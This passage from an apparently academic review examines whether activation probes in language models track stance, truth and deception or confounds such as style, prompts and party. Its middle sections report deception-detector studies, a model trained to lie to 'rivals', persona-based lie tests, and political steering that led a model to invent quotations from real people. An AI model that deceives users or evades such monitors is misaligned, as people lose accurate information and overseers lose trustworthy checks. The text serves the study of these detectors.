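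The theorem also concerns a new encoder, but an analyst of a language model usually has fixed representations and a linear probe. A simpler argument covers that case if the representation is a sum of content and style terms, h = Ac + Bt, where A and B are matrices. Rewording a text changes h by B times the change in t. If the rewordings vary every style variable independently, these differences span all the style directions, and any probe orthogonal to them depends only on content. Such a probe can detect stance only if the stance direction lies partly outside the span of the style directions.

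### The thousand essays, reworded

If rewording changes only the style coordinate, all the differences lie along (0, 1), and a probe that ignores that direction reads s, as with the speech researchers' method. The correlation ρ does not affect this, because each difference compares two versions of the same essay. The method works even if ρ is 1 and the original essays include no casual supporters, because rewording creates them. If the stance coordinate is noisy and the noise is the same in both versions, the probe is the earlier stance-only rule, with 84% accuracy in every group.

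Now suppose the rewriter also shifts the stance by δ for each unit of style. The differences then lie along (δ, 1), and the probe that ignores these differences outputs s − δt. If δ is 0.2, a formal essay scores 0.4 lower than a casual one that takes the same position.

Such a shift can arise even if the rewriter favours neither side. Suppose it switches the style of every essay and also softens the stance by 40%, from 1 to 0.6 or from −1 to −0.6. Subtracting the casual version from the formal one gives (0.4, 2) for the 900 essays whose style matches their side and (−0.4, 2) for the other 100. The average is (0.32, 2), so δ is 0.16. In general, δ is half the softening times ρ, so the rewriter's softening makes the result depend on the original correlation again. The damage is still modest compared with LEACE, which subtracted 0.8t from the stance, five times as much.

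### How rewriters change what a text means

Language models seem to change the content of what they rewrite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after feedback from an expert. Three language models received the first drafts and the same feedback, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

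The students' revisions changed the essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed them much more and moved them all in a similar direction, into a region that contained no human essays. This happened even when the instructions asked for minimal edits. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model asked to correct the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

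The size of the shift is weaker evidence than the examples, because Abdulhai and colleagues measured it with sentence embeddings. These are vectors meant to capture the meaning of a text, but they also vary with its wording, so the measured shift probably mixes changes in meaning with changes in style.

The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral nearly 70% more often, the same kind of softening as in the calculation above. However, the participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have used it more.

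The direction of the change may also vary between collections. In *CLEAR* (2025), rewriting by language models made English arguments more negative in sentiment and a set of German arguments more positive. Sentiment is different from stance, but an analyst who measured δ in one language should not assume it is the same in another.

One remedy is to compare two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original. *RATE* (2024) introduces this to measure how an attribute such as sentiment affects a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. The method rewrites a text to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out habits that appear in everything the rewriter produces.

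In the essays, this works perfectly if the softening happens only once, because both versions then have a stance of 0.6 or −0.6. If each rewrite softens the stance by another 40%, δ becomes about −0.10, smaller in magnitude than before but with the opposite sign. The cancelling also has a drawback, because if every rewrite has the same polished vocabulary, vocabulary doesn't vary within the pairs and the probe can still use it to score texts by people.

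Experiments with images show that an encoder can fail when edits to a finished product do not match the underlying variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made pictures of seven kinds of object and controlled each object's position, rotation and colour. When they changed only the colours in the underlying scene, a classifier could identify the kind of object perfectly from the encoder's output. When they distorted the colours of the finished picture instead, the classifier's accuracy was only 42%. With small crops alone, it was 14%, no better than guessing. With small crops and colour distortion together, it was 100%.

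None of these edits changed the kind of object, so according to the theorem, the encoder should have kept that information every time. The researchers suspect that the encoder relied on shortcuts, other features that a single type of edit had left unchanged. Like these edits, paraphrasing changes a finished product, so varying several aspects of style together may be safer than only switching between formal and casual.

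The first premise is doubtful for text as well. "What a brilliant policy" can be sincere support or sarcastic opposition, so the same words can come from two combinations of stance and tone. The surrounding text often shows which is meant, but a short comment may have none.

### Kinds of rewording missing from training

Suppose the supporters' essays also tend to be longer, and the rewriter changes formality but never length. A probe can then use length and still give both versions of every essay the same score, so length counts as content under the theorem. If length agrees with stance in 900 of the thousand essays and the stance coordinate is noisy, a least-squares probe relies mostly on length, just as the earlier one relied on formality. The probe passes every test of invariance to the rewordings but does little better than chance on new essays where length and stance are unrelated.

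In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) tested what happens when training leaves out some kinds of rewording. They used 1,400 groups of sentences, each containing an original, about 24 rewordings and about 21 variants with a different meaning. The rewordings were of eight kinds: formal, casual, question, technical, simplified, verbose, passive and imperative.

The researchers learned 256 directions, called atoms, in the representations of each of seven language models. They trained the atoms to reconstruct the shifts caused by changes of meaning, using 32 atoms at a time, with a penalty for responding to rewordings. They measured selectivity by dividing the squared response to a change of meaning by the average squared response to rewordings in the same group. Selectivity ranged from 1.05 to 2.05 across the seven models, compared with 0.58 to 0.93 for ordinary PCA, which responded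 more to wording than to meaning.

They then retrained the atoms without two of the eight kinds of rewording and tested them on those two. The transfer ratio is the selectivity on the two withheld kinds divided by the selectivity on the six used in training.

| Kinds withheld | Selectivity on withheld kinds | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Question, passive | 1.86–3.32 | 1.06–1.30 |
| Casual, technical | 1.47–2.56 | 0.81–0.93 |
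| Simplified, verbose | 1.13–1.93 | 0.60–0.68 |

A second version, which adjusts each atom's strength to the text, had ratios of 0.60 to 0.69 in the hardest split. Selectivity stayed above 1 in every test, so the atoms responded more to meaning than to the unfamiliar rewordings. But in the hardest split they lost about a third or more of their selectivity.

The loss has two plausible explanations. None of the other six kinds is defined by a change in length, so training may not have made the atoms insensitive to length. Alternatively, simplifying a sentence may remove part of its meaning and making it more verbose may add to it, in which case the atoms should respond to the change. Ahtesham and Zhong checked only a sample of the sentences by hand. An analyst should include such rewordings in training if the first explanation is correct and leave them out if the second is.

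The choice of rewriter model also mattered. Atoms trained on Mistral's sentences did better on Qwen's, with transfer ratios of 1.09 to 1.75, while atoms trained on Qwen's sentences had ratios of only 0.31 to 0.71 on Mistral's. These low ratios exaggerate the problem, because the Qwen-trained atoms started from a very high selectivity. On Mistral's sentences, they were still more selective than the Mistral-trained atoms in all seven models, so a transfer ratio alone can be a poor guide to which training set is better.

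The results by type of change are mildly encouraging for stance. Ahtesham and Zhong report them for six models, in which selectivity was highest for negation, ranging from 1.69 to 4.82, and a stance often depends on a negation. Selectivity was below 1 when the variant replaced one thing with another, such as dolphins with whales. However, the sentences are mostly factual questions and requests, and the experiment did not test stance.

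### Wording that is part of the stance

Some expressions may be impossible to reword in a way that changes the style but not the stance. Hedging is the mildest case. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) treats a more cautious tone as one of five ordinary reasons for polishing academic text, and also instructs the rewriter to preserve the meaning. But "the policy may lower rents" asserts less than "the policy lowers rents". Hedging usually doesn't affect a stance label that is just "for" or "against", but it does change one that records how strongly the writer holds the view.

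Stance and style are harder to separate in loaded and coded phrases. "Death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, but people who call it a death tax usually want to abolish it. A slur can refer to the same people as a neutral word while expressing contempt for them. Someone who argues politely with an opponent may be following a convention or showing respect.

One view is that such wording is evidence of a stance but not part of it. A writer can make the same proposal to abolish the tax under either name. On this view, a stance probe should ignore the name, however well it predicts the label. Otherwise the probe may misclassify a writer who uses "death tax" only to criticise the term.

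The other view is that the wording is part of the stance. If the target is a person's attitude to a group, replacing a slur with a neutral word removes some of what the analyst wants to measure. If the target is respect for other people, being polite to an opponent can be a way of respecting them, not just a sign of it. The second premise then fails however good the rewriter is, and δ is no longer an error that better paraphrasing could remove.

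The first view fits a position on a stated policy question, and the second fits attitudes and many values. We can't use the mathematics to choose between them, because whatever the rewordings leave unchanged counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the same point about images, where the choice of edits implicitly defines content and style.

The analyst therefore has to decide what the target is before generating any paraphrases. One way to apply the decision is to have people rate the stance of each version without seeing the other, and keep only the pairs whose ratings match. The choice of raters matters for coded phrases, since people who don't know the code will see no difference between the versions. If replacing a phrase changes the ratings, the phrase has to count as content, and the probe may then use it, even in an essay that quotes a slur to condemn it.

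## Truth and deception probes under changes of wording

Researchers have studied probes for truth and deception more closely than probes for stance, partly because the labels are easier to check. Anyone can look up whether Krasnodar is in Russia, for example. But the true and false texts used to train a probe usually differ in something besides truth, so these probes have the same problem as a stance probe trained on the thousand essays.

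### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" copy learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and the "dishonest" copy learned plausible wrong answers. A linear probe told the two copies' activations apart with an AUROC of 1.000 in four of the models and 0.9997 in the fifth.

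Zolfaghari then applied the same direction to 106 held-out questions, reworded in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, got a very different result with the same benchmark. They left the models unchanged and had them read a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 questions. In one model, Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to questions it had not seen.

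| | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | Two fine-tuned copies of a model | Correct and incorrect answers in one unchanged model |
| What changes | The question | The answer |
| How it changes | New words, new structure or back-translation | A fixed phrase in front, such as "Simply put," |
| AUROC with original wording | At least 0.9997 | 0.91–0.94 on unseen questions |
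| AUROC with new wording | 0.52–0.59 | 0.926 |

The second test barely changes the wording. Its "paraphrases" are the original answer and the same answer after one of four lead-ins, such as "The answer is:" or "To be precise,". The answer still ends with the same word, where the probe reads the activation. Cho and colleagues report a 7% drop from the AUROC of 0.998 on the training answers, but other probes on this model scored 0.91 to 0.94 on unseen questions without a lead-in. The drop therefore comes mostly from the new questions. The result shows that the probe still works when a stock phrase comes before the answer, but it doesn't show whether the probe works when the answer itself is reworded.

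The first test rewords the questions, but two other results make it doubtful that rewording caused the collapse. The same kind of probe, trained on TruthfulQA, scored at least 0.993 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on other subjects, in four of the five models. A direction that depended on the exact phrasing of the training questions should have failed there too. The three kinds of rewording also gave scores within 0.02 of one another in every model, although they change a question in quite different ways.

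Zolfaghari's limitations section suggests another explanation. The original computing environment was lost, so the copies used in the paraphrase test may have been fine-tuned with different settings from those in the main experiment. If the direction came from one pair of copies and the test activations from another, the score could have fallen even with the original wording. Scoring the original questions with the new copies would test this, but the paper compares the paraphrase scores only with the main results.

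A control experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on, so fine-tuning itself evidently leaves detectable differences between copies. In the main experiment, every honest example came from one copy and every dishonest example from the other, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the copy. The direction that separated the control copies differed from that of the honesty probe (cosine below 0.05), but this does not rule the problem out, because each pair of copies may differ in its own way.

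The two probes also behave in opposite ways on new datasets. Zolfaghari's transferred almost perfectly to MMLU, as expected if it detected the copy. When Cho and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA, the average AUROC on three other datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. A probe can therefore pass a mild paraphrase test and still depend on the kind of true and false answers in one benchmark.

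### A weak probe or a weak representation

When a probe fails on reworded text, the information may still be in the representation, along a direction the probe does not use. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by training and testing new probes on the altered text. They added typos, negated statements, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability.

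On simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as perplexity rose, at about the same rate for linear and nonlinear probes. It fell faster when the researchers asked the model directly whether the statement was true instead of using a probe. The same decline appeared on three other datasets and in other model families, and even on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

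Haller and colleagues conclude that the representation of truth itself depends on familiar wording. Typos and translation errors may explain some of the loss more simply, since a typo in a name, for example, can obscure which fact a statement is about. But if their conclusion is right, no choice of direction will make a probe both accurate and unaffected by unusual wording.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) detect lies by asking the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and applying a probe to the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They also tried "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" They trained a separate probe for each wording, so this comparison does not test whether a probe trained on one wording works on another. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and honest answers) was 0.82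 for the original question and 0.79 for each of the others.

The method therefore works with all three questions, but these figures don't show that a single probe would work with all of them. A probe that had learned to detect "yes" from the first question would give the wrong answer on the other two, where "yes" denies a lie instead of admitting one.

### Negation as a controlled confound

Researchers can use negation to create and remove a confound exactly. The statement "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" is true, and the city matches the country. "The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa" is also true, but the city and country do not match. If the training set contains only affirmative statements, truth and matching always coincide, so a probe may learn either one.

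Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a truth direction fitted on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann found the same failure in a nonlinear truth probe. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions, one that separates true from false statements of both kinds and one that reverses under negation.

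To see how this works, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p (the polarity) be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The representation is then

h = τg + τpq + everything else,

where g is the shared truth direction and q is the polarity-sensitive one. The product τp is +1 exactly when the city matches the country.

For affirmative statements, p is always 1, so the arrow between the class means points along g + q. If we leave out everything else, this probe gives a negated statement the score

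τ(g + q) · (g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²).

If g and q are equally long, every negated statement scores zero, so the probe cannot tell true ones from false ones. If g has length 1 and q has length 2, true negated statements score −3 and false ones +3, so the AUROC is 0. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the q terms cancel in both class means, and the difference between the means points along g alone.

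The affirmative training set is like a collection of essays in which every supporter writes formally and every opponent writes casually. Adding negated statements helps, but adding more affirmative ones would not.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The same algebra applies to a probe trained on honest behaviour and used to catch lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) sets up a game in which the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) contains a secret value of 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The expected answer is therefore truth times role, just as matching was truth times polarity.

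Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted truth probes to its final layer. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. An AUROC near zero means that the first probe ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, which it could not do without information related to the truth. The low score therefore does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

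Truth and the expected answer are identical with allies, so a "truth probe" trained only on allies is also an "expected-answer probe". With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them always add up to one. This relationship, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, doesn't determine which property the probe will track. In two other models, which failed to learn the game and gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

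The mixed probe's gain does not come only from separating the labels, because the probe also had about twice as many training examples, including rival conversations labelled with the truth. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may only be detecting information copied from the prompt.

In a second experiment, Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of a system prompt that told an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. A probe fitted to ally conversations under a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival conversations under all 14 wordings. When Jayabahu instead fitted a new probe for each wording, again on allies only, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, the reference probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080, although both had perfect scores on allies. Refitting can therefore make a representation look sensitive to wording when the instability is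 in the probe.

### The Goldowsky-Dill probe and harmless falsehoods

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained deception probes that several later studies have tested. One version is trained on true scientific facts, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at every token of the fact except the last five, so it uses only the part of the sentence that could still end truthfully or falsely. At test time, the scores are averaged over the response tokens.

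Jayabahu reports that this version detected strategic deception in new settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. But each fact is worded the same in both classes, and only the instruction before it differs. The label therefore records what the model was told to do, and the probe could learn any effect of that instruction. A second version uses role-play, in which a character has a reason to either tell the truth or deceive someone.

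In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like failures of AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts that lead to false or misleading sentences with no intent to deceive. One has the model complete a statement sarcastically, another has it play "wrong answers only", and a third has it recite a line as an actor rehearsing the part of a student with a fabricated excuse. Every response counts as honest, so any response that a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

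The false positive rates were between 87% and 100% for sarcasm, wrong answers, recital and a counterfactual task. They were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive line, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the false positive rate was 96% for the role-play probe and 4% for the instruction probe.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, falsehood or the topic of deception instead of an intent to deceive. The low rates for translation and paraphrase may result from averaging scores over the whole response, though the probes might also sometimes recognise a harmless task. In the published examples, the model surrounds the translated or paraphrased line with comments such as "Here's a paraphrased version", which dilute the average, while the recited line has no such comments. The rates also depend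 on the cut-off, so we cannot tell from them whether the probes would still rank real lies above sarcasm.

A sarcastic falsehood is still false, so a probe meant to detect falsehoods could be right to flag it. Researchers have to choose what the probe should detect before calling such flags errors.

### Personas that state falsehoods sincerely

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made the opposite choice from Gupta and colleagues. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. Their reason is that a user receives the same misinformation either way. A probe that flags a medieval peasant's error raises a false alarm in one study, while a probe that flags a medieval physician's error succeeds in the other.

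They collected answers to 1,486 questions from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question as an assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a British wizard. They then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions.

In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, the assistant's for true answers and a character's for false ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. A third test compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, when the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]".

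The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one that the researchers trained. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training contrast | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
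| "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive instruction | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True or false reply to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statement, affirmative and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-based probes did well when the prompt revealed the answer but fell below chance when it did not. The researchers tested whether the probes failed because the inserted answer was one the model would not have given. When they placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991, so inserted text alone does not explain the failure.

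DolusChat, a large set of paired replies, does better here because its two classes share the same prompts. Its scores also stayed high on both Gemma models, at 0.934 and 0.955 in the second test. The probe trained on affirmative and negated statements has the same advantage and was stable on Llama, but its score dropped to 0.215 on Gemma 4, so using the same prompts for both classes in training does not guarantee a good result.

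### Breaking the link between truth and obedience

Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test on Llama. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but only 0.196 on the first persona test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built it from the answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?"

The training data may explain this. The true and false statements follow the request "Please state a fact", so a false statement does not do what the user asked. Truth and obedience therefore coincide throughout the training set. Negation breaks the link between truth and matching, but not the link between truth and obedience.

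Von Klinski and colleagues weakened the correlation between truth and obedience by making a third of the training data forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt says "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both possible answers and labels "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction. If we count a false statement as disobedient in the other two-thirds of the data, the correlation falls from 1 to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

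The correlation did not have to reach zero. With exact codes, as in the essays, a probe can ignore the nuisance at any correlation below 1. Noise in the target would make the nuisance useful for prediction. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training set to produce it. The persona results are better evidence, since no characters appeared in training. The new probe scored at least 0.900 in both persona tests on all three models, and none of the earlier probes did.

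Some of the improvement came from changing where the probe reads its activation rather than from the training texts. The oldest version of the statement probe reads the last token of the statement and scored 0.628 on the first persona test. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised the score to 0.900. Adding a chat format made little difference, and the forced-opposite questions then raised it to 0.980. On the obedience test, however, the new reading position raised the score only from 0.070 to 0.164, and only the forced-opposite questions solved the problem.

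Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on the obedience test and on similar tests for answer probability and agreement with a character's private belief, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The new probe's worst result for a single character was 0.693, for the British wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training text describes fictional worlds so extensively that models mix facts from those worlds with real ones.

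Adding generated text to a training set can introduce a new confound. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam from one to ten real examples, plus imitations written by a language model. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style. Only the spam class contained imitations, so that style was correlated with the label. Generating examples for both classes would weaken the correlation if the generator wrote both in the same style.

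## Political stance and human values in model activations

Researchers can look up the facts they use to train truth probes, but they cannot look up what a writer thinks of a policy. They usually label texts by a proxy for stance, such as the writer's party, a vote in parliament or the newspaper that published the text. Parties and newspapers also differ in their topics, writers and tone, so a probe can predict these labels well without detecting stance.

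### A partisan direction in congressional tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023 to train probes that predict the author's party from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first five layers, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18, which Tam chose for further experiments, the AUROC was 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

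The direction between the two parties' mean representations did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. But the trained probe also uses a single direction, and a simpler explanation is that correlated coordinates can produce such a gap even if partisanship has only one dimension. Suppose one coordinate contains the party code, +1 or −1, plus an unrelated quantity with a standard deviation of 3, and another coordinate contains only that quantity. The party means differ only in the first coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.68. A trained probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first and separate the parties perfectly.

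Every text is a tweet by a member of Congress, so the design rules out differences of platform and profession, but not of topic, and Tam's analysis suggests that topic matters. Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and looked at the features that best predicted party. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. The 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Republicans. Another responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top 30 were all by Democrats. Such features may reflect what a party talks about, or whether it is in power, as much as what it supports.

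The probe may also recognise individual authors. A few hundred people wrote most of these tweets, and if cross-validation divides the tweets at random, the same people appear in the training and test sets. Tam mentions that Senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, a greeting with no partisan content. A probe trained on his earlier greetings could still label a new one Republican. Testing only on members whose tweets were excluded from training would rule this out.

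### What the direction changes in the output

Tam then steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. This is good evidence that the direction affects more than the model's ability to recognise a party.

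Other examples look less like a change in stance. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right, but it cited a Democratic senator in one case and medical associations in the other. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea mostly associated with Democrats, steering left produced an invented quotation in which Barack Obama calls it a threat to democracy, pairing a speaker from the expected side with the other side's position. Steering right produced an argument that the change would be constitutional.

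The model also invented quotations from several other real people. When asked where to live, it recommended Portland and Seattle when steered left and Oklahoma City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy did not change. The direction therefore seems to combine policy positions with typical sources, vocabulary and places. Tam acknowledges that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets, and that the study covers only one model. The paper gives examples of stance reversals but no rate across the 150 prompts, so we cannot tell how often steering changed the stance as expected.

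Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral. The model completed the prompt about Senator Bernie Sanders with a plain biography, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with a criticism of the policy. Tam suggests this could be because the model has a general lean, because partisanship occupies other directions too, or because later layers rebuild it.

### How much a party label predicts

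Cao and Drinkall (2024), in *Language Models Learn Metadata*, measured how well a speaker's vote can be predicted without the text of the speech. They used 33,311 speeches from the British Parliament, each labelled with whether the speaker voted for the motion under debate. Their simplest model uses only the speaker's party and the party of the person who proposed the motion, and estimates how often members of one party vote for the other's motions.

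| Information used | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, split by date |
|---|---|---|
| The two parties | 80% | 73% |
| Text | 75% | 64% |
| Text and the two parties | 86% | 76% |

On the random split, the party rule beat the best previous system, which used both text and party and reached 76%. A stance classifier for parliamentary speeches could therefore reach 80% by recognising the speaker's party from style or vocabulary.

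The text classifier lost 11 points on the split by date. In a random split, speeches about the same motion can appear in both training and test sets, so a classifier can learn how people voted on that motion. Splitting by date prevents this, though it also tests the classifier on new subjects.

The party rule gets about one vote in five wrong on the random split, for instance when a member rebels against the party. Measuring a classifier's accuracy on those votes separately is a useful test of whether it detects stance or party, which overall accuracy hides. A classifier that detects stance should do about as well on them as on the rest, while one that mostly recognises party should fall well below 50%. Votes are still an imperfect label for the speech, because members sometimes criticise a motion and then vote for it out of loyalty.

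### Comparing articles on the same story

Comparing texts about the same event is one way to rule out topic. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, collected 3.7 million political articles from 11 American news outlets, which they classed as left, centre or right. They grouped articles from different outlets that appeared within three days of each other and shared many words and names. In one group, about Donald Trump's positive COVID-19 test, a left-wing site accused him of lying, while two right-wing outlets reported that he thanked supporters.

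They used these groups to continue training RoBERTa. Each training example has three articles: an anchor, a positive and a negative. If d is the distance between two articles' representations and δ is a chosen margin, the loss is

max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + δ).

The loss is zero when the negative is at least δ further from the anchor than the positive is. For example, if the positive is at distance 1.0, the negative is at distance 1.2, and δ is 0.5, the loss is 0.3.

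Under the ideology objective, all three articles cover the same story, and only the negative comes from the other political side. A model could still reduce this loss by recognising an outlet's standard phrases, so the story objective uses a negative from the same outlet as the anchor but about a different story. This penalises the model for grouping articles by outlet.

They tested the results on six tasks that involved identifying the ideology of a text or its author, and five that involved identifying a stance towards a named person or issue. The table gives average F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false positives (100 is perfect). The second row shows an earlier method, retrained on the new articles, that compares articles on the same broad topic.

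| Further training | Ideology | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa) | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| Same topic | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Ideology objective | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Ideology and story objectives | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| Full POLITICS model | 68.6 | 66.6 |

The full model also learns to fill in hidden words, with extra weight on names and words that express sentiment. Comparing articles on the same topic improved ideology prediction but made stance detection five points worse. The two tasks evidently depend on partly different information, so a good ideology score is weak evidence that a model can detect stance.

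The story objective mattered mainly for stance. Removing it from the full model raised the ideology average by only 0.2 points but lowered the stance average by 2.7. On news articles where people had labelled the author's attitude to a person or organisation, the drop was 10.8 points. That task has only 450 training articles, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

This design holds the story fixed and discourages the use of outlet style, but it still labels each article's ideology by its outlet, so every *New York Times* article counts as left, whatever it argues. Tone can also vary with ideology. In the COVID-19 example, the accusation of lying is both harsher in tone and more hostile to Trump, so the comparison cannot separate tone from stance.

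### Four political dimensions

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, avoided differences between authors and outlets by having one model write all the training texts. They gave GPT-4o 970 news headlines and asked for a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each. They also divided the left–right axis into four dimensions:

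- Economic: equality against the market.
- Diplomatic: global against national interests.
- Civil: liberty against authority.
- Social: progress against tradition.

A single left-right axis can be misleading because some parties are right-wing on immigration but left-wing on economics. Hu and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each political dimension in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At layer 8 of one Llama model, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although the first is a left-wing position and the second a right-wing one. At layer 28, the correlation was −0.17.

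The researchers conclude that the model separates the concepts in its later layers. But the method behind these figures finds the direction in which the differences between left and right statements vary most, and in an early layer that direction could reflect wording. Low correlation in a late layer doesn't prove that the concepts are independent either, because each dimension has its own topics and keywords.

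On new statements from the same generator, GPT-4o, the linear probes' best accuracies across layers, averaged over the four dimensions, were between 92% and 96%, depending on the model. On statements from a political questionnaire and a media-bias survey, the separate probes for each dimension kept their high accuracy, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis did worse. These results are better evidence that the separate probes detect stance rather than style, since neither source shares GPT-4o's writing style.

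In training, these probes could be separating left from right by tone or vocabulary, but not by topic, author or outlet, because GPT-4o wrote both sides from the same headline. GPT-4o received key terms such as "equality" and "market" to define the two sides, and it may have written about redistribution in a more compassionate tone than about low taxes. One could check this by generating a compassionate and a businesslike version of each statement.

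### Erasing the source of political documents

Political scientists often combine documents from different places, such as bills and newspaper articles. When they group these documents automatically by their vectors, the groups tend to reflect the source instead of the subject. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to remove the source. They model a document's vector as

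X = B₁Z + B₂C + B₃U + E,

where Z is the content of interest, C is the known source, U stands for other unwanted properties that nobody has recorded, and E is noise. The matrices B₁, B₂ and B₃ determine how each one affects the vector.

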